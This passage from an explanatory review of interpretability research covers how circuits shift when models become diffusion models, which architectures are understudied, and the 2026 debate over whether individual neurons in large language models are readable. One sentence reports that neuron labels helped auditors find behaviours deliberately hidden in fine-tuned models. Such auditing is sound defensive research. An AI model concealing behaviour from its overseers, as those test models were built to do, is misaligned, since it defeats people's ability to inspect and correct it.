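| Years | 450 | 18.7 → 14.4 | 100 | 17.3 → 11.7 |
| Countdown | 16 | 16.5 → 4.8 | 60 | 17.1 → 5.3 |
| Infilling | 370 | 13.7 → 3.8 | 35 | 13.1 → 3.9 |

On Countdown and infilling, the important computation moved about ten layers earlier in both pairs. Most of the top connections changed even on the names and years tasks, so Kong and colleagues understate the change when they describe those tasks as largely preserving the old pathways or changing only modestly. Connection counts are not very reliable, though, because Makou and colleagues found that many connections in a copying circuit are interchangeable. The shift in depth is better evidence, and it held up when Kong and colleagues resampled the prompts and varied the number of connections.

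Here the starting weights were the same and the architecture was nearly the same, but the finding failed to carry over on some tasks. The new objective is a plausible cause, since a model with access to the whole sequence could benefit from combining information across it early. But the training data also changed, and Kong and colleagues attribute the shift to the whole adaptation process. Other researchers have started building tools for these models, including sparse autoencoders in *DLM-Scope* (2026).

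### Which architectures researchers have hardly studied

Sorting the main comparisons by what they test reveals how uneven the coverage is:

| Study | Models | Largest model, in weights | What it tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paulo and colleagues | Mamba, RWKV, transformers | 7 billion | Tool |
| Wang, Ge and colleagues | Mamba, transformers | 160 million | Tool, finding |
| Arora and colleagues | Seven architectures | Very small | Finding, explanation |
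| Xu | Dense and mixture-of-experts transformers | 7 billion | Tool, finding |
| Wilam | Dense transformers | 7 billion | Finding |
| Jiralerspong and Bricken | Transformers | 20 billion | Tool, finding |
| Tigges and colleagues | Dense transformers | 12 billion | Finding |
| Lieberum and colleagues | Dense transformer | 70 billion | Tool |
| Kong and colleagues | Ordinary and diffusion transformers | 7 billion | Finding |

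Most of the research studies dense transformers that generate text from left to right. Only the study with the smallest models changed an architecture to find out why a circuit has the form it does. Researchers have applied interpretability tools to recurrent models with billions of weights, but the detailed comparison of a Mamba circuit with a transformer's used a model with 130 million weights. *Understanding AI from the Inside* lists basic questions about state-space models as open, including how they store and update information in their states, whether those states use superposition, and how to trace a cause from one state to the next.

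Large hybrids of Mamba and attention are among the least studied designs. Based is technically a hybrid, but it has no Mamba layers, and Arora and colleagues' versions were tiny. Paulo and colleagues left out a 7-billion-weight hybrid because its attention layers put it outside their definition of a recurrent network. A hybrid might use attention, its state or both for the same recall task, so we can't tell what it will do from findings about the two pure designs.

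Some research has looked specifically at mixture-of-experts models, including work by Lasy and colleagues on routers and by Herbst and colleagues on individual experts. But OLMoE, with 7 billion weights and 64 experts per layer, is much smaller than the Marin model described earlier, which has 535 billion weights and 384 experts per layer. This gap matters more than the others for now because many of the largest language models use a mixture-of-experts design.

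Claims about "neural networks" are therefore often claims about dense transformers, and often about Pythia in particular. Much of the apparent agreement between architectures could come from shared data, since Pythia, the small Mamba model and several of the RWKV models were all trained on the Pile. Differences between model families are also hard to attribute to architecture, because the models differ in training text, recipe and seed as well. Separating these causes would require training several architectures on the same text, with several seeds each, at a size where the models can handle tasks harder than copying names.

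## Whether single neurons can be read in modern models

The simplest way to study a new model would be to read its neurons one by one. Neurons are already part of the network, so researchers would not have to train a sparse autoencoder and then measure how much it left out. Most researchers had given up on this idea by 2023. New studies of large language models reopened the question in late 2026, and much of the debate is now about how much a list of labelled neurons would explain.

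### Why researchers gave up on neurons

The best-known evidence came from InceptionV1, where one neuron responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues also described a circuit in which the car feature seemed to spread from one detector to a set of dog neurons. They suspected that the network was storing "car" across neurons that also detect other things, in a combination that later layers could decode.

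In 2022, Elhage, Hume and colleagues offered a theory of why a network would do this. The smallest case has two features, a and b, and a single number to store them in. Suppose each feature is either on (1) or off (0), and the network stores

h = a − b

The network recovers a as ReLU(h) and b as ReLU(−h). If only a is on, h is 1 and the network correctly recovers 1 and 0. If only b is on, h is −1 and it recovers 0 and 1. But if both are on, they cancel, so h is 0 and the network wrongly recovers 0 for both.

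The benefit of storing both features depends on how often they occur together. If each is on with probability p, independently of the other, both outputs are wrong by 1 with probability p², so the average squared error is 2p². A network that stored only a, and always output 0 for b, would have an average squared error of p. When p is 0.01, the errors are 0.0002 and 0.01, so storing both features makes the error 50 times smaller. When p is 0.5, there is no advantage.

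This calculation does not depend on what the features mean. A network could represent cats and cars in the same neuron just because they seldom appear in the same picture. Many pairings could also work about equally well, so a researcher would learn almost nothing from finding two features in one neuron.

Attempts to score neurons in language models were just as discouraging. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata recalls two from 2023. Anthropic's *Towards Monosemanticity* rated neurons in a small one-layer model on a scale up to 14, and the median neuron scored 0, meaning the rater could form no hypothesis about it. An OpenAI project that Cammarata started used one language model to write explanations for another's neurons, and found about 1.7% of the neurons interpretable by its most generous measure.

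Single units did not seem easier to interpret in larger vision models. In *Scale Alone Does Not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) showed people images that activated a unit strongly or weakly, then asked which of two new images would activate it more. People did no better on units from larger models or from models trained on more data. No newer model was easier to interpret than GoogLeNet, also called InceptionV1. For AlexNet, an even older image network, *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* reports that neurons were harder for people to understand than principal components, the directions along which activations vary most, and gave a less complete account of the network.

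None of this proved that superposition was the cause, because neurons can be polysemantic without it. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* also stresses this point. Suppose one neuron computes a + b and another computes a − b, where a and b are features. Both neurons respond to both features, so both are polysemantic. But the network has no superposition, because it has only two features for two neurons, and the features' directions, (1, 1) and (1, −1), are at right angles.

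### Cammarata's change of mind

An essay published in October 2026 argues that researchers can study most neurons directly, and that Nick Cammarata and much of the field misread the classic examples. Cammarata, who helped find the original car circuit, is now a researcher at the interpretability company Goodfire. The essay came out on 15 October, according to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'* (2026).

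In the new reading, according to *Media Monitor* (2026), a short summary of a report in *MIT Technology Review*, the cat-and-car neuron responds to a V shape that cats and cars share. Cammarata makes a different correction for the car circuit, which is that no later neuron reads "car" from that combination of dog neurons, so there is no reason to think the network was storing "car" there. Cammarata never saw another circuit like it and knows of no other published example.

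The correction to the circuit is more convincing than the V-shape explanation, because researchers can check the weights to see whether later neurons use a combination. The V shape is an explanation after the fact, and people can find something in common between almost any two objects. It would be more persuasive with evidence that the neuron also responds to V shapes in other objects and stops responding to cats and cars when the shape is hidden.

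Cammarata attributes most of the remaining polysemanticity to "recursive generalization", in which a neuron first detects one thing and then comes to detect related things as well. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Someone who saw only the final neuron might think it detected two unrelated things.

Training the same architecture from different random seeds could help distinguish superposition from recursive generalization. If features share a neuron merely because they seldom occur together, as in superposition, the pairings should differ between seeds. Similar combinations should tend to recur if neurons instead extend from one feature to related ones, as in recursive generalization. The comparisons across seeds described earlier did not test this because they matched whole neurons by their activations.

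In the essay's cleanest experiment, Cammarata retrained InceptionV1 at the same size and on the same data, but with architectural changes that engineers had since developed to help deep layers learn. Almost none of the neurons in the original network's last layer were easy to interpret, compared with 99% to 100% in the retrained one. Versions across a 300-fold range of sizes were also broadly readable. In small versions, one neuron might respond to cars in general, while larger ones had separate neurons for many kinds of car. Cammarata concludes that the late layers of the old architecture had been poorly trained and that weak tools made them look even worse.

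This is good evidence that architecture affects readability, because size and data stayed the same. It fits poorly with Zimmermann and colleagues' finding that newer vision models were no easier to read. The results may differ because Zimmermann's participants judged each unit from a few pictures, whereas Cammarata had studied these networks for months and could follow circuits.

The last layer of InceptionV1 is also an easy case. It has 1,024 neurons for 1,000 image classes, or about one neuron per class, so even a believer in superposition would not expect much packing there. The small versions are a better test because they presumably have fewer neurons than classes. Cammarata reports that their neurons became coarser instead of mixing unrelated things.

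### The 90% estimate

Cammarata reports results from preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, a dense transformer language model. Roughly 90% of neuron poles had one main job, often with small related offshoots. About 7% had two related jobs, and 2% to 4% were not yet understood. Cammarata also reports similar results for mixture-of-experts models and for models with up to trillions of weights, such as Kimi K3.

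This 90% is not directly comparable with the 1.7% from 2023, because the models, the tools and the standard for a good explanation have all changed. The new figure also counts the positive and negative poles of a neuron as separate units. In the example with two features in one number, positive values mean a and negative values mean b, so counting by poles gives two clean units, each representing one feature. Separating the signs is sensible because later layers can tell them apart, but it means that even a perfect score would be compatible with the simplest kind of superposition.

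Cammarata says the figure depends on whether one counts the same idiom in two languages as one thing or two, and on how weak an activation one includes. One neuron detects the *Titanic* at high activations but also responds to other voyages, steam engines and technology of the period at low ones. Some of its activations looked unrelated until the researchers, whose tool used only the preceding text, noticed that the word "boat" was about to appear. Cammarata regards the single score as a rough guide and kept it mainly because early readers wanted a number.

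Goodfire sells interpretability, so it gains if customers believe models are readable. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye* reports that OpenAI held talks with Goodfire about an acquisition or partnership, and that OpenAI's chief executive was particularly interested in Cammarata's work. Goodfire's commercial interest is a good reason to want outsiders to repeat the results, though it doesn't make them wrong.

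### What a neuron adds to the residual stream

Most older studies described a neuron by the inputs that activate it. Shone and Dunlap (2026) also looked at the neuron's output in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*. They did the work in a fellowship programme at Anthropic.

If the two weighted sums in a current language model's neuron are g (the gate) and u, its activation is usually

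g × σ(g) × u, where σ(g) = 1 / (1 + e^−g)

If g is 2 and u is −1.5, the activation is 1.76 × (−1.5) = −2.64. If g is −4 instead, the gate is nearly closed and the activation is only 0.11. The neuron then multiplies its activation by a fixed list of numbers, w, and adds the result to the residual stream. So whatever text activates it, the neuron can only add a positive or negative multiple of w.

This gives a sharper test of arbitrary packing. If a neuron responded to both cats and cars, as unrelated features, with the same sign, w would have to represent both. Whenever the neuron responded to a cat, it would also add some "car" to the stream, and other neurons would have to cancel it.

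Shone and Dunlap used the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, to translate w into words. A Jacobian is a table of slopes, which here show how later activations change when earlier ones change. The lens averages these tables over many positions in many texts to get one linear map per layer, which converts a direction into the words that direction makes more likely.

One example is neuron 2760 in layer 28 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. It is active when the model is about to name John the Ripper, a program for cracking passwords, and also when it is about to name the author of the fourth Gospel. In both cases the neuron adds "John", but judged by its inputs it looks like a mixture of computer security and the Bible. An automated description of the texts that activate it did not mention John.

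Shone and Dunlap found that neurons added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. They also moved neurons' outputs to other layers and found that the outputs kept roughly the same meaning across most of the model. Making a model get a fact wrong usually required changing many neurons, but those neurons generally represented concepts related to the fact.

These results are the best independent support for Cammarata, but they depend on the lens. The lens describes a direction by the words that direction makes more likely, so it could miss information that a later attention head uses but that does not make any particular word more likely. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, also report that some positions contribute very noisy slopes that corrupt the J-lens average. They have developed a version that leaves most of these out.

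A follow-up by Shone and Dunlap, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), tested whether neurons are useful in practice. They chose neurons based on the texts that activated them and on their outputs, without training anything. These neurons generally detected harmful text better than keyword or similarity searches did, but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Their output vectors steered a model's behaviour about as well as trained methods did. Neurons also helped an auditor find behaviours that researchers had hidden in fine-tuned models.

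### How many neurons a prediction needs

Even easily labeled neurons are of little use for explaining a model's predictions if each prediction depends on small contributions from most of them. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues at Goodfire (2026) tested whether this is the case in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. For each token and layer, they kept the 320 strongest of the 4,096 activations in the chosen experts and set the other 92.2% to zero, which raised the model's loss by 2.9%.

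Tigges, Kowal and colleagues call this a modest effect. It looks larger when converted into training compute, as Bushnaq proposed for sparse autoencoders. Suppose the intact model has a loss of 2, of which 1.69 is unavoidable, as in the earlier example. A rise of 2.9% takes the loss to 2.058, and the avoidable part from 0.31 to 0.368. By the same scaling law, a model trained with about a third of the compute would have the same loss. This still compares well with OpenAI's autoencoder for GPT-4, where the equivalent was 10% of the compute for a single layer, though the models differ and the constants are rough.

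inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, asked whether the result holds elsewhere. This group tested 23 open models with 270 million to 35 billion weights, of which 17 were dense and six used a mixture of experts. They fixed the permitted rise in loss at 2.9% and measured how many neurons each model had to keep.

Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the total number of neurons grew 36-fold, so the number needed for each token rose by a factor of about 36 × 21.5 / 37.9, or 20. All four dense families showed the same pattern:

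| Family | Sizes, in weights | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5-fold |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1-fold |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3-fold |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4-fold |

Whether larger models are "cleaner" therefore depends on whether one cares about the share or the count. I think the count matters more to someone who wants to explain a prediction, because reading 286,000 neuron labels at one second each would take more than three days for a single token.

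The Goodfire figure also leaves out the model's shared expert, which is always on, unlike the experts that the router picks. The ablation did not touch the shared expert, and inneratom-ai calculates that with it included, the model kept about 18% of its active neurons instead of 7.8%. If the shared expert has 512 neurons, the share is (320 + 512) / (4,096 + 512), or 18%. When inneratom-ai ranked all the neurons together, the model needed 12% of them to stay within the same loss.

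Mixture-of-experts models raise a further problem, because an expert's neurons receive only the tokens that the router sends them. If a router sent one expert nothing but numbers, every neuron in it would appear to specialise in numbers. In two such models, inneratom-ai replaced the router's groups of tokens with groups made by k-means, a standard method for grouping similar items. Neurons measured on those groups looked almost as selective as before, so much of their apparent selectivity came from the grouping. inneratom-ai did not run this check on the model that Goodfire used, and the result may not apply there, because that model's choice of expert depends much less on which token is being routed.

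These counts seem hard to reconcile with the results of *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a study of subject-verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B, which has about 459,000 neurons. After "The parents", for example, the model should prefer "are" to "is". The researchers scored each neuron's effect on this preference, kept the highest-scoring ones, and replaced the rest with their average activations. They counted a neuron twice if they kept it at two different words. Keeping about 200 neurons reproduced the preference almost perfectly, and removing those neurons almost abolished it.

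The two results come from different tests. To explain why a model gives "are" a higher probability than "is", a researcher can ignore every neuron that affects both words equally. Keeping the loss nearly unchanged requires getting the probabilities of all possible next words about right. A small set of neurons can therefore pass the test of explaining one output rather than another, even when the full prediction depends on hundreds of thousands of neurons.

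Arora, Wu and colleagues also found a reason why neurons had done badly in earlier comparisons with sparse autoencoders. Those comparisons had used the MLP layer's output, which mixes the neurons together. When they used the activations before the mixing, the circuits were about 100 times smaller. A better way of scoring each neuron's effect then closed the remaining gap with autoencoder features.

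### Whether the descriptions predict anything

Giving a neuron a plausible description is easy. To find out whether such descriptions are any good, Tigges and colleagues had AI agents study neurons and describe them, then tested what another model could do with a description alone.

Researchers traced which earlier neurons activate each neuron and which later ones use its output, to work out what it does in different contexts. They then grouped similar cases into modes. Most neurons had one mode, or one that mattered far more than the rest. One neuron, for example, had a main mode for Colorado and a rare one for tornadoes. This method is stricter than checking whether the activating texts look alike, because two very different texts can involve the same computation.

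In the first test of the descriptions, a judge model predicted whether a neuron would fire in a passage and was right 95% of the time when the alternative was random text. This comparison is fairly easy, because a description such as "Colorado" is enough to separate passages about Colorado from random ones. The same description may not tell a researcher whether the neuron also fires on passages about Utah.

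The result also depends on how often the neuron fires. Suppose it fires in one passage out of 100, and the judge is wrong about 5% of the passages in which it fires and 5% of those in which it doesn't. Out of 10,000 passages, the judge would flag 95 of the 100 in which the neuron fires, but also 495 of the other 9,900. The neuron would fire in only about 16% of the flagged passages.

In a second, harder test, the researchers switched off a neuron, which damaged the model's predictions, and then replaced its activations with ones that a model had guessed token by token from the neuron's description. When the neuron was highly active, this repaired 73% of the repairable damage. Finally, they used the descriptions to write new text, which activated neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens. This would be unlikely if the descriptions were vague or fit the neurons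 only by accident.

The descriptions therefore predict a neuron's behaviour, at least roughly, without running the model. They work best on strong activations, which also affect the model's output most. Tigges and colleagues say that some neurons remain genuinely polysemantic. Their tests also don't establish how many neurons Cammarata's 90% would include under someone else's definition. When inneratom-ai published its results on 28 November 2026, it was planning a labelling study to check that figure.

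### What is left of superposition

Even if a transformer's neurons are readable, superposition could still occur in its residual stream. Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, argues that well-trained models working near full capacity pack extra features into the residual stream but not into the neurons.

One reason is that all the MLP layers share one stream, which has far fewer dimensions than the model has neurons. With four neurons per layer for each stream dimension, a 32-layer model has 128 neurons per dimension. If many of those neurons add different information, the stream needs overlapping directions much more than the neurons do.

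The other main reason is noise. Two random directions in a stream of 4,096 numbers typically overlap by about 1/64. If 100 other features are on at full strength, their overlaps produce a false reading of about √100 / 64, or 0.16. A neuron can filter out this error by staying off until its input is large enough. But if the neurons also held overlapping features, every layer would add interference of its own. Linsefors thinks the burden of correcting these errors would probably outweigh the benefit of the extra storage.

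Linsefors also cites results from VPD, a Goodfire method for splitting a model's weights into components. VPD found fewer active components than neurons in the MLP layers. If those layers were computing with many more features than neurons, we would expect more components, though this assumes that VPD finds most of them.

In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) of Anthropic study a consequence of superposition, connections that exist only because feature directions overlap. In the pentagon described earlier, an early feature that writes along one direction has a connection of 0.31 to a later feature that reads along the next. This connection looks like part of a mechanism even if the two features are unrelated. Anthropic researchers had earlier found many connections in Claude 3.5 Haiku between features that were never active together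 across millions of tokens. They suspected interference but had no further evidence.

To study such connections in a trained network, Turner and colleagues built a one-layer transformer in which they could score each connection by how much it affects the output and whether it helps. They still describe neurons as polysemantic, but this kind of interference requires only a crowded residual stream, so it would be a problem even if Linsefors is right and every neuron has a single function. A researcher could label two connected neurons correctly and still misinterpret the weight between them.

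Some of the disagreement comes from how a feature is defined. If a network had 100 neurons for general concepts and each fact used three of them, it could tell far more than 100 facts apart, because there are 161,700 ways to choose three neurons from 100. Every neuron would still have a simple meaning. The John neuron works like this, contributing to one fact about software and another about the Bible. The network fits the definition of superposition if each fact counts as a feature, because it then stores more features than neurons as overlapping combinations, but not if the features are "John", "software" and "Bible".

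Cammarata's car neuron involves a similar choice. Elhage, Hume and colleagues propose that a feature is whatever a large enough network would devote a neuron to. By that definition, each kind of car in the larger networks is a feature, and the small network has merged several features in one neuron. But superposition requires the features to remain recoverable from the network, and a neuron that responds the same way to vans and sports cars does not preserve the difference. To tell whether the features are in superposition or the distinction has been lost, researchers need to check whether later layers can still distinguish vans from sports cars, perhaps with the help of other neurons.

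In *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Hewitt (2026) questions the assumption, behind much of this work, that a direction has a fixed meaning. Hewitt trained a single steering vector that steered a language model towards four different tasks when added at four different strengths. Two vectors that each worked for one task steered the model towards an unrelated task when added together. Hewitt optimised these vectors to behave oddly, so they do not show that models normally use directions in this way. But they raise a problem for neurons as well as for superposition, because a neuron also writes along a fixed direction, and its label could be right only at some strengths.

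### Readable parts and explained computation

Several well-known researchers thought that the reaction to Cammarata's essay had gone too far. Jacob Hilton of ARC wrote that people understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of the best models, and that the essay gives the public an unrealistic picture of the field. Chris Potts of Stanford University said it is little more than a hunch and does not make the underlying problems easier. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind found the work interesting but did not think it significantly changed the overall picture. *Media Monitor* gives these comments in its summary of a report by *MIT Technology Review*.

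Potts was responding in October, before the technical studies appeared. There is now evidence that many neurons have a describable function, but the second half of the complaint still holds. Nanda's view fits a decision that predates the essay. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda and colleagues explained in December 2025 that their team had moved from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems where they could measure progress directly. For someone who has made that choice, a better unit for reverse-engineering is welcome but does not change what to work on next.

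Cammarata's 90% and Hilton's 0.01% can both be right, because they measure different things. Suppose a network has two layers of 1,000 neurons, and every neuron in the first layer affects every neuron in the second. Someone who has labelled 900 neurons in each layer has labelled 90% of the neurons. But there are a million connections between the layers, so if the same person can explain what 100 of them do, they have explained 0.01% of the connections.

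A real transformer has many more layers, and it also has attention heads. A list of MLP neurons doesn't explain why a head attended to one word rather than another. The labels are also much less exact than the neurons. The label "Fires on Colorado" leaves out how strongly the neuron responds to "Denver" and what happens when 50 other neurons make a different prediction more likely.

Hilton's standard is unusually demanding. By ARC's test, nobody has fully explained even the trained network with 432 weights. Researchers have no agreed unit for measuring how much of a computation they have explained, so "less than 0.01%" is a judgement about how much remains, no more exact than the 90% figure and perhaps less so.

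According to *Media Monitor*, Cammarata accepted part of the criticism, saying that some readers had taken the claims too far, that the news was not a full solution, and that it is still unclear how much combinations of neurons matter.

Neurons may also have to be labelled again for every model. Only a few per cent of neurons in GPT-2 had a close match in a copy trained with another seed, so a label from one model usually has no obvious neuron to apply to in another. Relabelling every model would once have been impractical, but it is less of a problem now that AI agents can write and test the descriptions. Even then, only the labelling method carries over between models.

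When the model completed the Colosseum sentence with "Rome", good neuron labels might have let a researcher see that neurons for Italy and for capital cities were active. This is a useful start, and more than most researchers expected from single neurons in 2023. To explain why the model did not answer "Paris", the researcher would still have to find out what activated those neurons, which of them changed the answer, and how later layers combined the neurons' outputs.
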